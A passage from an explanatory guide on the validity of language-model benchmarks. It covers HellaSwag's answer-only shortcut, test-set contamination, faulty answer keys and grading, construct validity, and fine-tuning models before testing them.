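| Noisy but informative: averages over several runs differ clearly, but single runs often disagree | Whether one failed run or unstable prompt causes most of the scatter | Keep it. Add seeds or questions, or use a smoother score. Don't decide on single runs |
| Stable, but with no pretraining benefit | Whether both models had equal tuning, and whether other model families or smaller training sets show a benefit | If none does, leave it out of the ranking of pretrained models, but report the result as evidence about pretraining |
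| Flat at chance | Whether scoring by answer text, partial hints or a larger model produces a rise | Keep it out of averages for small models, and test it again at a stated larger size |
| Falling with scale | Whether people agree with the labels, and whether several families decline over a wide range of sizes | Correct or remove it if the labels are wrong. Otherwise keep it and report it separately |
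| Saturated: the best models score near the maximum and differ by less than the noise | Whether wrong labels have lowered the maximum possible score | Use it for small models and early checkpoints, and find a harder benchmark for strong ones |

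## What a benchmark that passes can still fail to measure

HellaSwag does well on most of the checks described so far. In the ten runs by Madaan and colleagues, its seed variation was only 0.21 points and its scores rose almost without interruption. It is meant to test common sense. A model reads the beginning of a description and picks the most sensible of four endings. But the checks would give the same results if models picked the right endings for some other reason.

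### Choosing an ending without the beginning

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the beginnings and had ten models choose among the endings alone. Guessing would score 25%. These are the results for five of the models, added up from the published breakdown.

| Model | Accuracy with the beginning | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 46% | 37% |
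| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 62% | 47% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 70% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 84% | 62% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 87% | 65% |

OLMo 2 leads Pythia by 41 points when the test items include their beginning, which describes the situation the models are meant to reason about. Without the beginning, OLMo 2 still leads by 28 points, about two-thirds as much.

The likely reason is that HellaSwag's makers took the right endings from existing text but generated the wrong ones with the original GPT, a weak model by current standards. Chizhov and colleagues used a language model to annotate all 10,042 questions, and it found utterly implausible wording in at least one wrong ending for 85% of them, including a suggestion to try "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. Length is another clue, since Llama 3.2 scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

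Chizhov and colleagues emphasise that about 68% of predictions stayed the same when the beginning was removed. That figure is harder to interpret than the accuracies, because the beginning and the style of the endings may both point to the same answer. Including the beginning adds 9 to 22 points of accuracy for the models in the table. HellaSwag seems to measure some common sense and a lot of skill at spotting bad writing.

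HellaSwag would probably pass the baseline check anyway, as would a reading test that models can answer from general knowledge. A model needs to be trained on a lot of English to recognise which ending sounds natural, and pretraining provides that. Chizhov and colleagues tested no model without pretraining, but a small network trained only on HellaSwag's examples would have far less English to learn from.

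The remedy is to hide part of the input from the pretrained models themselves, using models of several sizes. When Chizhov and colleagues did this with a 12-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on Winogrande, which asks which of two options fits a gap in a sentence, fell from 59% to 50%, which is chance. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, accuracy fell only from 86% to 77%. PIQA, unlike Winogrande, therefore has a problem similar to HellaSwag's.

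HellaSwag's total score also varies little between seeds even though many individual answers change, because most of the changes cancel out. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) found that answers from 410-million-parameter models changed more from seed to seed on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC Challenge than on other benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the typical margin between answers was tiny, so a small change in the model could flip its choice.

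### Leaked answers that look like scaling

*Contamination* means that test questions have got into a model's training data. Larger models memorise better, so contamination can make scores rise with model size, which evaluators take as a good sign. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of contamination in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by adding questions from seven benchmarks to the pretraining text of four models. They repeated some questions more often than others and left out 10,000. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter.

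| Parameters | Questions never leaked | Leaked 4 times | Leaked 12 times | Leaked 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Accuracy rises by 9.8 points from the smallest model to the largest on the clean questions, and by 19.5 points on those leaked four times. An evaluator who didn't know about the leak would conclude that the second set was twice as good at distinguishing models by size. Heavy leakage is easier to notice because even the smallest model scores near the maximum and the trend disappears.

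Contamination can also create a trend that would not otherwise exist. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models this small solve almost none of the problems unless they have seen them in training. Scores stayed near zero with up to ten copies and rose sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero, because the models had memorised solutions without learning any maths they could use on other problems.

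More training on clean text weakens the effect of contamination. Bordt and colleagues found that a 124-million-parameter model could forget even questions it had seen 144 times, after clean training on five times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) still found a significant effect of 144 repetitions after the same relative amount of clean training, so an evaluator can't rely on a model forgetting the questions it has seen.

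The advantage a model gets from leaked test answers can also fade during pretraining and return after fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of two test sets near the start. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. They then fine-tuned both kinds on separate training questions, and the contaminated models moved ahead by more than 2 points in nearly every case. The error bars leave out seed variation, so the consistency across models is better evidence than any single gap. After fine-tuning, larger models also gained more on the leaked maths questions relative to altered versions of them.

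Public models used to screen a benchmark may be contaminated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent models that had not yet been post-trained. Each model received a few solved examples and a question, and could keep writing after its answer. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, continued with other test questions that were not in its prompt. Over many prompts, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions and 80% of GSM8K's with their answers.

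The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This correction is deliberately harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. Without leakage, ERNIE might have scored anywhere between those figures, or lower if the test missed some leaks. The results therefore don't support ranking ERNIE first, but they don't show its correct rank either. None of the four models reproduced any HellaSwag questions, so the test gives no evidence that leakage explains HellaSwag's shortcut.

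The best check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind, or change the details of the old ones, and compare how scores change with model size on the new and published questions. If scores rise much faster on the published questions, contamination is a likely cause. Repeating the comparison after fine-tuning would help catch leaks that pretraining on clean data has hidden.

### Wrong answers that every seed repeats

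The answer key is the same for every seed, so mistakes in it don't make scores vary more between seeds. MMLU scored by answer text was one of the steadier benchmarks in Madaan and colleagues' runs, despite the errors in its labels. Faults in the scoring software are also the same for every seed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions wrong, and they worked with its developers to fix it.

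Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the pattern of right and wrong answers to find faulty questions. They start from the common practice of reporting a single average score. If that average holds all the information about a model's ability, every question must follow the curve from item response theory with the same discrimination. Stronger models are then more likely to be right on every question, so results on any two questions should have a positive correlation. A wrong answer key can make the correlation negative. Suppose two of 40 strong models choose the answer that the key wrongly gives as correct, while ten of 40 weak models choose it by guessing. Being marked right on that question then has a correlation of −0.28 with being a strong model.

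For each of nine benchmarks, the team used results from 40 to 91 models to calculate every question's average correlation with the other questions. Reviewers, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, then inspected the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real fault.

Some of the faults would be hard to find any other way. Text-recognition software had misread a seven as a three in a Thai exam, which removed the right answer from the options. One prompt in a safety benchmark used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird scored better.

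Grading errors can be more common than bad questions. A language model reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K, and people confirmed that about 30 were invalid. Of those, 93% had grading problems, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00". An earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest.

Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news article about the research, gives the impression that 5% of thousands of benchmarks are invalid. In the paper, the 5% refers to questions in GSM8K.

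The method's main limitation is that it compares each question with the rest of the benchmark. If nearly all the questions share a fault, as in HellaSwag, they will correlate well with one another and none will stand out. A sound question may also look suspicious because it tests a different ability from the others. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) adds that mixed question types and systematic grading errors make the assumptions behind such statistics less likely to hold.

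Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. That rules the method out for many specialised datasets, where only a handful of models exist. Experts can instead answer a random sample of the questions, which is slower but doesn't depend on the models.

### Defining the ability before testing it

To show that picking the best ending demonstrates common sense, benchmark makers need to define common sense and argue that the task is connected to it. Clean labels and fresh questions cannot establish that connection. The Oxford-led review *Measuring what Matters* examined how often benchmark makers provide such a definition and argument. Its team searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark.

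About 78% of the reviewed papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that their benchmark measured it, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same paper often disagreed (their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at the conferences it covered.

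The review notes that the people who write AIME, a maths competition without calculators, choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. Because all the questions share this feature, neither examining the scores nor retraining the models would reveal the gap. The same scores can also support one claim but not another. The review considers GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths but is more cautious about using it to measure logical reasoning.

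*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) reviews about 110 critical publications and lists construct validity among the systemic problems with benchmarks. The review also notes that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help classify powerful models, so the problem matters outside research too.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that need only the scores from several benchmarks. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree (*convergent validity*), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If a maths benchmark ranked models the same way as a reading test, it would be hard to argue that the benchmark measured maths in particular.

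### Giving every model the same training before the test

Convergent validity is often poor when evaluators test language models as released. Zhang and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.55 between their two maths benchmarks, little higher than the average of 0.52 across all 24 benchmarks.

The researchers fine-tuned all 61 models on each benchmark's training examples before testing them, to even out how much practice the models had had at each task. Each model went through the examples five times at each of three learning rates, and the researchers kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. The average τ rose to 0.76, so two benchmarks now put about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The τ between the two maths benchmarks reached 0.84.

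This suggests that an ordinary ranking reflects both how good a starting point a model is for fine-tuning and how much training it has already had on the task. The combination matters to someone who will use the model as released, but someone who will fine-tune it should care mainly about the starting point, because fine-tuning provides the training on the task.

The new rankings do worse on discriminant validity. Rankings from benchmarks in different fields, such as medicine and language understanding, often agreed nearly as well as rankings from benchmarks in the same field. A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models pretrained with more compute scored higher on it. After this training, a model's rank on a maths benchmark is better evidence of its general quality than of its maths ability in particular.

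Some of this agreement probably comes from the wide range of model sizes, since the largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. The team also dropped six benchmarks that behaved oddly in fine-tuning, such as those on which more than a fifth of the models didn't improve.

Agreement also doesn't prove that the benchmarks measure the right thing. HellaSwag was one of the 24 benchmarks, and fine-tuning on it may teach every model to spot badly written endings. Chizhov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned on answer options alone learned to pick the right ones. Fine-tuning could also bring back leaked answers, as it did in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments. Evaluators still need to hide part of the input and test on new questions afterwards.

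The procedure takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues produced 1,464 fine-tuned models and tried three learning rates for each, which implies about 4,400 training runs. The procedure also needs a training set, which many newer benchmarks lack, and some companies don't let customers easily fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers would need fewer benchmarks, since each one predicts the others better. That would offset some of the extra compute for a developer who only wants a general ranking.

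### Assumptions behind small trials and public models

Conclusions drawn from small trials or public models can be wrong even when the benchmark measures the right ability. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) groups the possible problems by four kinds of validity. An experiment has *statistical validity* if its estimate is reliable despite noise, *internal validity* if the supposed cause produced the effect, *external validity* if the effect would also occur in the model of interest, and *construct validity* if the experiment changed and measured what the researchers intended. Repeating runs with new seeds addresses only statistical validity.

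| Conclusion | Usual evidence | Assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A will produce a better large model than text B | Small models trained on each | The order stays the same at full size | Train some pairs of larger models |
| A new architecture improved scores | Public models with and without it | Nothing else explains the difference, such as better training data | Train two models that differ only in architecture |
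| Adding maths text to pretraining would help | A finished model fine-tuned on maths text | Fine-tuning has the same effect as pretraining | Add the text during pretraining, at a smaller size if necessary |
| One model is better at the full benchmark | Scores on a small sample of its questions | The sample ranks the best models correctly | Run the full benchmark on the best models |

The first assumption, that small-scale results hold at full size, is safest for pretraining loss. König and colleagues cite a project that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Training more small models would make a comparison between training texts more precise at small scale, but it could not show that the result holds at full size.

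Comparing public models avoids the problem of size but makes it hard to establish causes. Newer models often have both newer architectures and training data that more closely resembles popular benchmarks, so either could explain a higher score. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but companies often keep their training data secret. The same problem affects screening, because a benchmark may seem to respond to model size when the larger models score higher only because their training data resembles it more closely.

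Fine-tuning models before testing them removes some of these differences in preparation, but König and colleagues warn that it also changes what the benchmark measures. The score then reflects how well a model adapts to the task, which may differ from how much it learned in pretraining.

Bordt and colleagues saved a lot of compute by fitting many comparisons into one training run, with questions that had different numbers of leaked copies in the same pretraining text. The weakness of this design is that they had to assume memorising one question didn't help with another. They filtered out near-duplicates to make this more plausible. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided the assumption by training a separate model for every number of copies, but the compute this took limited them to models of at most 344 million parameters.

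König and colleagues recommend using several research strategies where possible, since each has different weaknesses. A developer might find that models trained on text A do better in small trials, and that public models trained on similar text also do well. The small-trial result could reverse at full size, and the public models could do well for some other reason, but it is less likely that both would mislead in the same direction. If the choice justifies a lot of compute, training one larger pair of models is the more direct test.
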